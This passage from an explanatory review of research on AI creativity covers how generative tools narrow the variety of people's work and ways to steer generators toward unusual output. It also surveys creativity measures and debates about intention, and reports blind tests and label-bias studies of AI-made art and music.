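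Press coverage of the loop experiment blurred these distinctions. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) presented the end points of unsupervised loops as a general habit of image generators. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) took the experiment as a sign of what happens when AI trains on its own output, although the experiment involved no training.

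### Artists who adopted the tools

The largest early study of whether people's work becomes more alike when they use AI is Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, published in March 2024. They analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing website, about 5,800 of whom had adopted text-to-image tools, and compared how adopters' work changed with how other users' work changed over the same period.

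Adopters posted about 7 extra works in the month they started and 15 extra in the next, then settled at a level above their old one. Their output rose by 25% on average. Six months after adoption, viewers marked their works as favourites 3% of the time, up from 2%.

Zhou and Lee measured novelty as the distance between works' features, separately for subject matter and visual style. Average novelty fell for both. The most novel subjects became more novel, though the increase was only marginally statistically significant, while the most novel styles became less novel. The researchers suspect that AI adopters settle on a style they like and reuse prompt formulas that produce it.

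Artists choose when to adopt AI, so new enthusiasm could lead someone both to try it and to post more. Zhou and Lee ran several checks for this and concluded that it did not drive their results.

Higher output can explain how the average falls while the best ideas improve. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, found that a smaller share of adopters' works were novel, but that adopters produced more novel works in total. As a hypothetical example, if an artist goes from one novel picture in 10 to two in 40, the share of novel pictures halves while their number doubles. The study found no benefit from combining people with AI beyond this gain in volume.

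### When everyone uses the same assistant

Average novelty on one website does not measure how variety changes as more people use a tool. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, tested this in November with short texts instead of pictures. Participants either proposed a hypothesis for an odd event, such as stars vanishing one by one, or wrote a story of three to five sentences from three given words. People explained the vanishing stars as an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud or aliens draining energy, while the AI proposed a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

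The team defined collective diversity as the average dissimilarity of two answers picked at random. If a share x of the group uses the assistant, then

diversity = (1 − x)² D_H + 2x(1 − x) D_HA + x² D_A

where D_H is the dissimilarity of two answers by people working alone, D_A that of two answers by AI users, and D_HA that of one of each. Setting D_H to 1, the team found in one test that answers copied straight from a single model had a D_A of 0.33. If an AI answer is as unlike a human one as two human answers are unlike each other, D_HA is also 1 and the formula shrinks to 1 − 0.67x².

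Diversity would then be 0.96 when a quarter of the group copies the AI, 0.83 at half, 0.62 at three quarters and 0.33 when everyone does. Early adoption barely reduces diversity because two random answers rarely both come from the AI. In a separate test, participants could choose whether to accept the AI's answer. Half did, and diversity was 0.84. That group's answers scored 24% higher for quality and took 40% less time than those of people working alone, so each person had good reason to accept.

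*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) had already found the same conflict in short stories. Ideas from a language model made the stories more enjoyable but also more similar to each other. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma.

Letting the AI offer ideas while people wrote the answer restored much of the variety. So did replacing the single model with a mixture of models, each told to answer as a particular character, such as a crime-novel enthusiast. In one check, three people grouped answers that expressed much the same hypothesis, without knowing their source. The table gives the average number of groups among 20 answers.

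| Source of the 20 answers | Different hypotheses |
|---|---|
| People alone | 7.5 |
| One model, copied | 1.8 |
| Mixture of models and characters, copied | 7.2 |
| People, with ideas from one model | 7.7 |
| People, with ideas from the mixture | 8.5 |

In the main experiments, when people copied the answers, giving the characters to a single model produced more than half of the mixture's benefit. That model's output was narrow by default, but a one-sentence instruction widened it. When people used the AI's ideas to write stories, the stories were still slightly less diverse than those written by people alone.

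The same arithmetic would apply to pictures, but the figures might be different. A picture contains many more choices than a one-sentence hypothesis, and it is harder for people to put into their own words.

### Steering away from the typical

The claim that a model cannot produce less typical work is the weakest of the three, because researchers have made image generators do so in several ways. One way is to change who or what picks the ideas. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) uses two small language models trained on lists of concepts in paintings. One estimates how well concepts fit together in a single work, and the other estimates how likely they are to occur in the same artist's output. The program looks for combinations that fit together but that few artists would have thought of.

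It generates 256 candidates and ranks them on each model, with 1 the most likely. The score of a candidate is

0.15 × (256 − rank for fit) − 0.85 × (256 − rank for familiarity)

A combination ranked 20th for fit and 240th for familiarity scores 35.4 − 13.6 = 21.8, compared with −165.2 for one ranked 20th on both and −11.2 for one ranked 240th on both. GPT-4o then turns the chosen concepts into a prompt for an image generator. In one example, the concepts woman, Japanese woodblock print, machinery, knife and hunter became a huntress in a kimono with a robotic arm.

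Artiles and colleagues compared this method with art students, GPT-4o and random choice, using the same image generator for all four. In 5,000 paired comparisons, the method's pictures came close to the students' for originality. Its lead over GPT-4o was not statistically significant and, on the usual reading of the scores, meant winning about 51% of the time. It clearly beat GPT-4o on harmony, or how well the elements went together.

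The difference in variety was much larger. Across runs with different starting concepts, 59% of GPT-4o's suggestions from a fixed list had already appeared in another run. When it could suggest anything, the figure was 74.3%, though that counted near-synonyms as repeats. It kept suggesting bioluminescence, cyberpunk and dreamlike scenes, despite instructions to be novel. The sampler repeated itself about as rarely as the students did. So GPT-4o's suggestions reduced variety more than the image generator did, at least in this system.

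In *Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models*, Song and Elgammal (2026) changed the generator instead. Unlike Elgammal's earlier Creative Adversarial Network, which rewarded pictures that fitted no known style, their method needs no list of styles. It uses Kandinsky 2.1, which turns a prompt into a CLIP embedding (a list of numbers) and then turns the embedding into a picture.

1. Generate 5,000 lists for an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a vehicle", and fit a bell-shaped distribution to them.
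2. Adjust the list for the word "vehicle", or a small set of added weights, so that new results become less probable under that distribution.
3. Whenever a result's match with the original prompt falls too low, pull it back.
4. Every 25 steps, ask a model that can read images whether the picture still shows a vehicle, and stop if it does not.

In a bell-shaped distribution, a value three standard deviations from the centre is 90 times less probable than one at the centre. The method moves this far from the centre in 50 dimensions at once and produces unusual vehicles in under two minutes.

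The last two steps matter because nonsensical images are improbable too. When Song and Elgammal generated images of aliens without these steps, people's creativity ratings rose from 1 to about 4 out of 5, then fell to 0 as the pictures stopped showing aliens. When only the image check was missing, a "fruit" became a human figure decorated with small fruits.

In paired comparisons, 75% of participants found the method's vehicles more creative than those of ConceptLab, an earlier system that excludes familiar subtypes, and 70.8% preferred its aliens. The comparison did not include images made from a person's carefully written prompt. The alien ratings are also not fully independent, because the survey showed raters an ordinary output as its example of a score of 1.

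"Improbable" here means improbable for the Kandinsky image model, and such an image may not be new to art. The search can also produce the same features repeatedly. When the program adjusted the word "creative" in the prompt instead of "handbag", it tended to settle on vivid colours, because they were an efficient way to make an image unusual.

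## What counts as creative: criteria, measures and the dispute over intention

A measure of creativity can't rely on novelty alone, because random static is more unusual than any painting. Boden's definition adds surprise and value but doesn't specify how to score them. Researchers in computational creativity, the field that builds and studies creative programs, have proposed several ways to do so. *Evaluating Computational Creativity* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2018) describes the field's subject as systems that "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". That wording doesn't settle who counts as unbiased, or whether observers should look only at the finished work.

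### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, judges a program's creativity only by its finished work, for two reasons. People judge a painter without knowing what went on in the painter's head, so inspecting a program's workings would hold it to a different standard. And if the definition required a certain mechanism, nobody could use it to find out which mechanisms produce creativity.

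In Ritchie's scheme, judges rate each output from 0 to 1 on two scales. Typicality is how clearly the item belongs to its kind, for example whether a supposed poem is a poem. Quality is how good an example of that kind it is. Ritchie avoids asking judges about novelty because they would compare the work with everything they had ever seen, not with what the program had been given. Ritchie instead assesses novelty through low typicality and comparison with the "inspiring set", the examples that influenced the program. For a neural generator, that is roughly the training set.

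Eighteen criteria combine these ratings. Suppose a program makes ten landscapes. Judges find seven typical, five of them good, and three odd, one of them good. Two of the ten are copies from the inspiring set. Four of the criteria then give:

- good outputs as a share of all outputs: 6/10
- outputs both good and odd, as a share of all outputs: 1/10
- good outputs as a share of the odd ones: 1/3
- outputs that are not copies, as a share of all outputs: 8/10

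The program meets a criterion if the figure exceeds a threshold the evaluator chooses. Ritchie does not say how many criteria a creative program must meet, so two evaluators could judge the same ten landscapes and disagree about whether the program is creative.

Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, tests the scheme on an absurd imaginary program called RASTER. It fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels with random black and white dots, and starts again unless the result nearly matches a random picture from the web. There are more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible grids, so in practice RASTER would never finish, but anything it did produce would be recognisable. Only three of the criteria give RASTER a meaningful score, and it passes all three.

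Ventura is sure that RASTER is not creative, and suggests also counting how many attempts a program throws away. Everything RASTER produces is nearly a copy of a picture on the web. It counts as new only because Ventura leaves the web out of the inspiring set, on the grounds that those pictures do not guide the random search. Any novelty score depends on a similar decision about what to compare the work with.

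### Skill, appreciation and imagination

Simon Colton, who built a mathematical discovery program and an automated painter, thinks evaluators should also consider how a program works. His paper *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* proposes a framework in which people must perceive skill, appreciation and imagination in a system's behaviour to see it as creative. Roughly, the system must be able to make something, judge what it has made, and go beyond what it was given.

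The terms skill, appreciation and imagination are so loose that a program needs very little to qualify. A GAN's discriminator could be credited with appreciation because it scores every picture during training, though only for resemblance to the training set. Ventura argues that even RASTER has all three qualities, since its random search could pass for imagination, its matching test for appreciation and its recognisable pictures for skill. He also asks whether a program could qualify by promoting itself, if perception is what counts. The publicity for *Edmond de Belamy* shows that this is a practical worry.

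In the later paper *On Acid Drops and Teardrops*, Colton, Cook and colleagues call creativity an "essentially contested concept", meaning one whose proper use people will go on disputing. They also object to Turing-style tests, which compare a program's work with a person's, because they think such tests have strengthened an existing bias against software. DeepBach and the Creative Adversarial Network were tested in roughly this way.

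### Jordanous's procedure and Amabile's judges

In 2012 the computer scientist Anna Jordanous proposed that evaluators first state what creativity means for the kind of work in question, then turn that definition into testable standards, and finally test the system against each standard and report the results separately. To help with the definition, she compared the vocabulary of academic papers about creativity with that of papers on other subjects and grouped the distinctive words into 14 components, including originality, value, competence in the field, and social interaction.

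A developer can learn more from a profile across the 14 components than from a single score, because it shows where the system is weak. But results based on different definitions of creativity are hard to compare. One component is intention and emotional involvement, so an evaluator who weights it heavily may rule out a machine before testing it.

The psychologist Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, published in 1982, relies on judges instead of a detailed definition. It treats a work as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Participants all make the same kind of thing under the same conditions, such as a collage from an identical set of paper shapes. People who know the field then rate the works separately, each in a different random order, comparing them with one another rather than with masterpieces of the genre. The researcher does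 not train the judges, and checks afterwards how well they agreed.

A common measure of that agreement, for k judges whose ratings have an average correlation of r, is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If ten judges' ratings have an average correlation of only 0.2, the reliability of their average rating is 2/2.8, or 0.71, just above the 0.7 that researchers often treat as acceptable. The panel's average can therefore be fairly stable even though any two members often disagree. Judges can also agree because they share the habits of their time. The jury of the Paris Salon rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe* in 1863, and expert panels seem most likely to misjudge transformational work.

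### Fréchet distance

Panels are slow and expensive, so developers of generators usually rely on automatic scores. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance, which rises as guidance squeezes the variety out of a model's pictures. To compute it, a program runs a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through an ImageNet classifier and records the activations of a late layer, usually 2,048 numbers per picture. It then compares the averages and the spread of the two sets:

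d² = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the lists of average activations for the real and generated pictures. Σᵣ and Σ_g are tables that record how much each activation varies and which ones vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. With only one activation, the formula shrinks to

d² = (mᵣ − m_g)² + (sᵣ − s_g)²

where m is the average and s the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose one unit responds to blue, and its activation over a collection of real paintings has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Three invented generators would score as follows.

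| Generator | Average | Standard deviation | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the real paintings | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes nearly the same picture every time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Works in a new, much bluer palette | 7 | 2 | 9 |

A lower score is better, so the generator that copies gets a perfect score and the one with a new palette comes last, behind one with hardly any variety. In Ritchie's terms, the score measures the typicality of a whole set of pictures. It is useful for checking whether a generator has learned what photographs look like, but it is a poor measure of creativity because it ranks copying above novelty.

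The score can even fail to detect poor imitation, because it uses only the average and spread of the activations. An activation that is 2 in half the pictures and 6 in the other half has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. So does one that is 4 in three quarters of the pictures, 0 in an eighth and 8 in an eighth. The distance between the two sets is zero, although they are very different.

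### Novelty as distance

Other automatic scores reward difference. A program turns each picture into an embedding, such as CLIP's, and measures how far it is from a reference collection. One simple version is

novelty = 1 − highest cosine similarity to any reference picture

If two reference pictures have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a new picture at (0, 1) has similarities to them of 0 and 0.6. Its novelty is 1 minus the higher similarity, or 0.4. A copy of either reference picture has a novelty of 0. Zhou and Lee used a broadly similar measure of novelty.

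An embedding-based novelty score doesn't measure value, so static or a botched drawing may score very high. The score also depends on which features the embedding network has learned to distinguish. CLIP was trained on images with captions, which seldom describe brushwork, so it may place a new way of handling paint close to an old one. Such scores are more reliable for comparing thousands of works, where individual errors partly cancel out, than for deciding whether one picture is original.

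### People against image generators

Language models often beat the average person on verbal tests of creativity, such as listing unusual uses for an object. Visual tests have given a different result. In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (2025), Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues gave 12 abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 people without art training. Participants looked at each shape for 45 seconds, listed everything they could imagine it becoming, and spent up to two minutes drawing one of their ideas around it.

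The team then adjusted Stable Diffusion XL, a model from 2023, to imitate the participants' drawings, and gave it the same shapes. In one condition, the prompt asked for a children's monochrome drawing and included an idea from one of the human participants, such as "whale" or "camping tent". In the other, the prompt did not include an idea. This produced 1,000 drawings in four groups. In an online sample, 255 people who did not know where the drawings came from each rated 120 of them for liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity.

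On the study's combined scale, the artists scored 0.42 points higher than the non-artists, 0.51 higher than the generator with human ideas and 0.97 higher than the generator without them. The 0.09-point gap between the non-artists and the generator with human ideas was not statistically significant. This does not show that the two were equal, and the non-artists scored significantly higher on originality, aesthetics and curiosity.

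Rondini and colleagues conclude that image generators are not yet autonomous creative agents, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. In the condition without human ideas, the prompt asked for a drawing without naming a subject, and no part of the system had the task of choosing one. A chat model from 2026 could look at the shape and suggest a subject first, much as Artiles and colleagues' program chose the concepts for its pictures.

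A single underlying score also accounted for about 85% of the variation in the human ratings under the five headings, so people who liked a drawing generally found it original too. The study may have measured something closer to general approval than to creativity. The raters were members of the public, not the experienced judges that Amabile's method requires.

The team also had GPT-4o rate the drawings. Its scores were higher than people's and differed little between the groups, except that they were lower for the generator working without human ideas. This is a reason to be cautious about using a model in place of human judges, at least for drawings and with a model of that age.

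*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026) separates having a visual idea from drawing it. Text-only language models propose ideas for pictures, and human judges compare the finished images without knowing which model proposed each idea. The image check used 480 such judgments over 40 tasks. The paper compares six models only with one another, so it doesn't show where a person would rank.

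### Accidents and choices

None of these scores would satisfy someone who thinks creativity depends on what went on in the maker. The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines a person who knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and happen to form a beautiful, original picture. Few people would call that person creative. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) reviews the arguments philosophers have built on such cases. Many of these philosophers conclude that creativity requires conscious intention, partly because "creative" is a word of praise, and praise makes sense only for someone responsible for what happened.

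The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes a similar argument about generators. He told Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, that art is a concentrated form of intention, and that generative AI dilutes that intention by turning small inputs into big outputs. His argument depends on how many choices a person makes. A novelist decides on every sentence, whereas a Suno user can type a few words and leave the rest of the song to the model.

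Chiang also describes this in terms of degrees of freedom, the number of things a user can adjust separately. A pilot's controls need more of them than a steering wheel, and a program for making images needs a great many, which Photoshop has and a short prompt lacks. Chiang has no objection to using AI for inspiration. Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, but he still had to write the novel. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, Chiang adds that he cannot imagine a technology that would give writers more control over their sentences.

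The critic Henry Oliver agrees that AI writes poor poetry but disagrees about why. In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Oliver (2024) objects that Chiang treats the technology's nature as a barrier to good art of any sort, when the reason for the poor results so far is still somewhat mysterious.

A stronger reply uses Chiang's own standard. If choices are what matter, his argument works against typing one prompt and accepting the result. It is weaker against Jason Allen's 624 attempts, and weaker still against the 2026 systems that let a user edit one layer of a picture or one chorus of a song. Chiang could answer that choosing a picture is different from making it, since people who buy paintings also choose them. But photographers are artists, and they too choose among images that a machine has recorded. Counting choices also has odd results, since it would rank a patient copyist, who makes thousands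 of small decisions, above Duchamp, who made very few when he signed a urinal.

Chiang's second argument is about the audience. He doubts that anyone could respond to each picture from a machine that produced a new and moving one at every press of a button as they might to Picasso's *Guernica*, because knowing that the next was so easy to get would make each one disposable. This is partly a prediction about psychology, and experiments on labels can test some of it.

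### Art as a social act

The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann is more interested in who makes the choices than in how many there are. In *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), he argues that art is an interaction between social agents, meaning beings with something like the status of persons, to whom others owe empathy and ethical consideration. People don't accept software as an artist for the same reason they don't give presents to their coffee makers. This explains why a child's clumsy drawing counts as art and a honeycomb does not, which no test of skill could explain.

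Hertzmann also gives a reason to doubt that intention is enough. He imagines an "Intent Machine" that picks a news item and an attitude towards it, pays online workers to turn them into pictures, selects the best and writes the artist's statement. The machine supplies an intention for every work, but Hertzmann expects people would still credit whoever built it.

The best reply is that this is a theory of art and authorship, and creativity is a wider idea. People call evolution creative without regarding it as a social agent. Hertzmann also allows that people might one day accept a better AI as a true social agent, so the barrier depends on people's attitudes, which can change. The attitudes recorded so far fit Hertzmann's view. Pearson and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Moruzzi in which people rated artificial agents well below humans for both agency and creativity, and those who gave higher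 ratings for agency tended to give higher ratings for creativity too.

### Judging the product, the ability or the pair

Amabile takes the opposite position from Chiang. In a 2020 statement quoted by Pearson and colleagues, she says that judges "shouldn't need to know where a product came from". On her view, a work is creative if judges find it novel for its field and suited to its purpose. The obvious objection is Gaut's example of spilled paint, which may make an excellent picture even though the person who spilled it did nothing creative. Amabile's defenders can accept this and reply that they are rating the picture, not the person.

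Judging the product is easiest where there is an independent test of it. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said an AI proof of October 2026 "invents a completely new bizarre code", a mathematical construction unlike the known ones. Her description contrasts with the 2020 claim by Basalla and colleagues that deep learning could not change its own way of representing a problem, and with the still common view that neural networks can only remix. Mathematicians can test whether such a construction is correct, but art has no equivalent test, so the value of a strange picture depends on what people come to think of it.

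Pearson and colleagues look for a position between the two sides, starting from an analogy by the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan. A guitar tuned to an open chord sounds in harmony when someone strums it, and this is no accident even though the guitar has no intentions. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way. Pearson and colleagues add that one good result might still be a fluke, so a creative system must be able to produce new and valuable things repeatedly, in a way that is neither random nor formulaic.

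On this account, intention is evidence of creativity but not a requirement for it. Someone who says what they are going to make, and then makes it, probably has the ability. Other evidence includes repeated success, controlled unpredictability, and adapting to obstacles. The spilled paint does not qualify because the person could not do it again. The research on convergence is also relevant, because a generator that keeps returning to stormy lighthouses has less of the ability than its best picture suggests.

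The account's support from ordinary language is weaker. Pearson and colleagues counted the phrase "creative AI" in books and news articles and found a sharp rise, but they concede that some of the writers may be denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also be a name for a type of software. The account also leaves open how many good results are enough, as Ritchie did with his thresholds.

Another option is to judge the person and the tool together. Some theorists attribute the intention behind an AI picture jointly to the people who wrote the program, collected the training set and typed the prompt. Pearson and colleagues object that none of these people can foresee what a large model will produce, but they accept that this may be different when one person both builds and uses a small model. Anna Ridler, who used her own tulip photographs as the training set, is a good example.

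A joint score can be high even when one partner did almost nothing. Chiang imagines a kiosk where a customer types in an idea for a book. A librarian behind it finds the closest match in a large library, changes the names and hands it over. Together they have produced a readable book, but the customer is not its author.

An evaluator can estimate how much the person and the machine each contributed by changing one and keeping the other. Rondini and colleagues ran the same generator with and without human ideas. The ideas added 0.46 points, slightly more than the gap between artists and non-artists. At the kiosk, a different customer who typed the same sentence would get the same book. Replacing Ridler would change the tulips, the labels and the choice of what to show.

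## 2017–2026: Blind tests and the effect of the "made by AI" label

Teresa Amabile thinks that people who judge a creative work need not know where it came from, while Ted Chiang expects that knowing will change how they respond. Researchers have used two kinds of study. In a blind test, people see or hear works without being told who made them, and guess which ones a machine made. In a label experiment, everyone gets the same work, but the researchers tell some people that a person made it and others that AI did, then compare the ratings. Someone who cannot tell two songs apart may still like one of them less after learning that it came from Suno.

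### Listening tests

Many blind tests, including those of DeepBach and the Creative Adversarial Network, used works that the researchers had generated themselves. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) instead used songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit up to February 2025, and paired them with recordings by independent artists from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno.

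Each listener heard five pairs of songs, each with one AI song and one human song. Besides choosing one song, listeners could answer "both", "neither" or "I cannot tell". Two pairs were random. Another two matched songs of the same genre that a program comparing embeddings had rated as very similar, a rating it gave to fewer than 2.5% of possible pairs. The last pair tested attention, using the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose first line says that it is not human. Of the 653 people who logged in, the team kept the 308 who passed this check and had not heard any of the other songs before.

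Researchers call this a crossover design because every listener hears both random and similar pairs, in random order. A difference between the two scores therefore cannot come from one group of listeners being more perceptive.

When listeners picked one song in a pair as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs (no better than guessing), 66% for similar pairs, and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. But they picked a single song in only 57% of their answers. The rest were wrong or undecided, so listeners were right in 34% of all answers.

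Similar pairs may be easier because two songs in the same style differ mainly in features that reveal AI generation, such as the voice. However, the random pairs drew on only ten songs, so part of the gap may come from which songs were in each set. When the team's statistical model accounted for differences in difficulty between pairs, the gap was only marginally significant.

The listeners often commented on the singing. Some described a robotic voice or a noise at the end of each word, and one noticed air hitting the microphone on p's and b's. Listeners who commented on vocals, sound or production tended to answer correctly. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better than beginners, much as trained listeners had with DeepBach's chorales. People who already knew AI music services also did better, and older listeners did worse.

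The generator makes a large difference too. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners rated how human 76 songs sounded without being told that all of them came from AI. Suno's songs scored about 1.4 standard deviations higher than Stable Audio's. Results for "AI music" therefore apply to the particular systems and versions tested, and Suno has released new versions since these experiments.

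### Deezer's 97%

The best-known figure about AI music is that 97% of people can't tell it from human music. It comes from a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries that the polling firm Ipsos ran in October 2025 for the French streaming service Deezer. The survey included a blind test with two AI songs and one real one (Deezer, 2025). All three were rock, and the real one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

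In *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, O'Brien explains that Ipsos asked which of three tracks, if any, were completely AI-generated, and that anyone who got even one wrong counted as unable to tell. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right 12.5% of the time. If all 9,000 people had guessed this way, Deezer could still have reported that about 87.5% of them failed.

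Only 3% of people judged all three tracks correctly. Guessing would have given a pass rate of 12.5%, and with so many people the difference can't be luck. If people judged each track independently and equally well, they were right only 31% of the time (0.31³ ≈ 0.03). People who heard no difference would be right half the time, so something probably pushed them towards wrong answers.

The choice of songs may explain the low pass rate. If only 12% of people recognised the 1970 recording as human and everyone guessed at random on the other two tracks, 3% would get all three right. When O'Brien played Deezer's tracks to ten people, several thought one song was so obviously AI that it had to be a trap, so they guessed it was real. One person got all three right, and 43% of the individual judgements were correct.

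Another possible explanation is the set of answers people could choose from, which Deezer's release doesn't list. O'Brien's description suggests that people only marked the tracks they thought were AI. But if they could also answer "don't know" for each track and chose among the three answers at random, only 1 in 27 (3.7%) would pass, which is close to the reported figure.

The 97% figure reflects more than hearing, and three rock tracks are too few to support a claim about AI music in general. Deezer also had an interest in a striking result, because it labels AI tracks for its users and promotes its own detection tool. Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment is smaller but much more informative, because it used more songs and its answer options are public.

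### Pictures, and whether artists do better

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander showed his readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, in styles from Renaissance painting to digital illustration, and asked which ones people had made. More than 11,000 took part, and the median score was 60%.

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* that he rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and mostly avoided DALL-E's recognisable default style. He also tried to leave out human pictures with obvious giveaways. The test therefore measured how well people detect subtle differences between good pictures. They would probably have done better with a random sample of the AI images then online. Readable text is now common in generated pictures, so at least one of the faults he screened out has become rarer.

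*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed all 11,123 responses. The table combines some of its figures with Alexander's, and some of the groups overlap.

| Group | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "Basically zero" familiarity with human art | 59% | Chen and colleagues |
| Everyone | 61% | Astral Codex Ten |
| Regularly make or critique AI images | 65% | Chen and colleagues |
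| Professional artists | 66% | Astral Codex Ten |
| Art is their job or greatest passion | 67% | Chen and colleagues |
| Professional artists who hate AI art | 68% | Astral Codex Ten |

On average, professional artists got 33 of the 50 pictures right, only about three more than the typical participant. But five people got 49 right, which Alexander considers nearly impossible by luck.

He suggests that some artists notice small flaws that other people miss. His example is a digital artist called Ilzo, who disliked an AI picture of a ruined gateway because its ornaments did not resemble anything. "When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them," she told him. Her explanation is convincing, but the gateway is weak evidence that artists notice more than other people, because Chen and colleagues found that 91% of the people who had not chosen it as their favourite also called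 it AI.

Most participants seem to have judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. He estimated that, given equal numbers of human and AI pictures, they would call 75% of nineteenth-century-style paintings human but only 31% of digital pictures.

People do no better with recent pictures that look like photographs. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose 120 difficult images, some real photographs and the rest from Midjourney. The 165 participants saw 20 at a time and were right 54% of the time, with little improvement when they tried again. Identifying fake photographs is a different task from identifying generated paintings, so the two scores don't show a trend. The difficulty isn't limited to art. In one study covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic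 texts and 64% of human ones.

### What a label does to a picture

Label experiments hold the work constant, so any difference in ratings comes from what people believe about it. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people in all. Participants liked the same artwork less when it had an AI label, because they saw it as less creative and felt less awe.

Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University pooled the results of many of these studies in a meta-analysis, using 191 measured effects from work published between January 2017 and September 2024. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that the label had a moderate negative effect on how people interpreted a picture, including how profound and creative they found it. It had a small negative effect on feelings and judgements of beauty, and another on the perception of basic features such as colour.

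By a common convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a moderate one is about half. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, those effects are 0.3 and 0.75 points. So an AI label usually lowers a rating, but not by enough to make people dislike a picture they would otherwise like a lot.

The effect also varied a great deal. It was weaker among younger people, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij compares the reaction to early suspicion of photography and thinks it may fade. The age difference fits that prediction, but it would also appear if people became less tolerant of new methods as they got older. He also warns that many experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which is rarely how artists use it and may have exaggerated the effect.

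The preference that researchers measure can also depend on how they ask the question. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) compared ratings from 250 people with the choices 102 people made between two works. The choices showed a preference for human art that the rating scales did not reliably detect. Buyers and gallery visitors usually choose between works, so rating experiments may understate their preference for human art.

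### Guessing the label

Most pictures online have no reliable label, so people have to judge for themselves whether a human made them. Alexander had also asked his participants to pick their favourite picture. Chen and colleagues found that participants thought a human had made their favourite 77% of the time, while other participants thought this of the same pictures only 55% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones. Each of the 50 pictures was judged human-made more often by the people who picked it as their favourite than by everyone else.

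People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it. They may also take their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. The data can't separate these explanations, and both may be true.

Of the people who gave AI art the lowest score on a five-point scale, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of these believed it was human work. Yet this group averaged 64% on the whole test, the highest of any opinion group. Alexander suggests that they may be reacting to the flood of similar-looking AI pictures online, which his selection left out.

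Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which people rated ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT. Some participants read that a named poet had written each poem, and others read that an AI program had. Naming a poet raised the average rating by 0.81 points out of 7. That may overstate the preference for human work, because a poet's name carries prestige of its own. A third group, told nothing about authorship, gave 0.89 points more to the poems they believed were by humans. Yet this group rated the poems that were actually by AI higher on average than the human poems, 5.30 against 4.18.

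### Songs that people like but won't recommend

Label effects in music are less consistent. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. Asked in general terms, 88% of people said they preferred music made by humans. After less than a minute of listening, they rated an AI song as highly as one with a "human-made" label. But even those who enjoyed the AI music were 15–25% less willing to endorse it. "They like it, they just don't want to be seen liking it," Poe said. The pattern did not appear in a parallel test with poetry. The university's announcement omits the number of participants, so the precision of the percentages is unclear.

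A study of pop music by Suqi Chia and colleagues found no negative bias against music labeled as AI-made, according to PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias*. Wu and Holmes (2026) did find an effect, but they measured the stories listeners imagined, not how much they liked the music. People who believed that human-composed instrumental music was AI-generated were less likely to imagine a story while listening, and the stories they did imagine were less engaging.

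These results are compatible if a label affects what people find in music more than whether they enjoy its sound. The meta-analysis of pictures is consistent with this, since its largest effect was on meaning. These findings give Chiang some support, because knowing where a work came from seems to change how deeply people engage with it. But an experiment with one label on one song can't test his stronger claim about an endless supply of such works.

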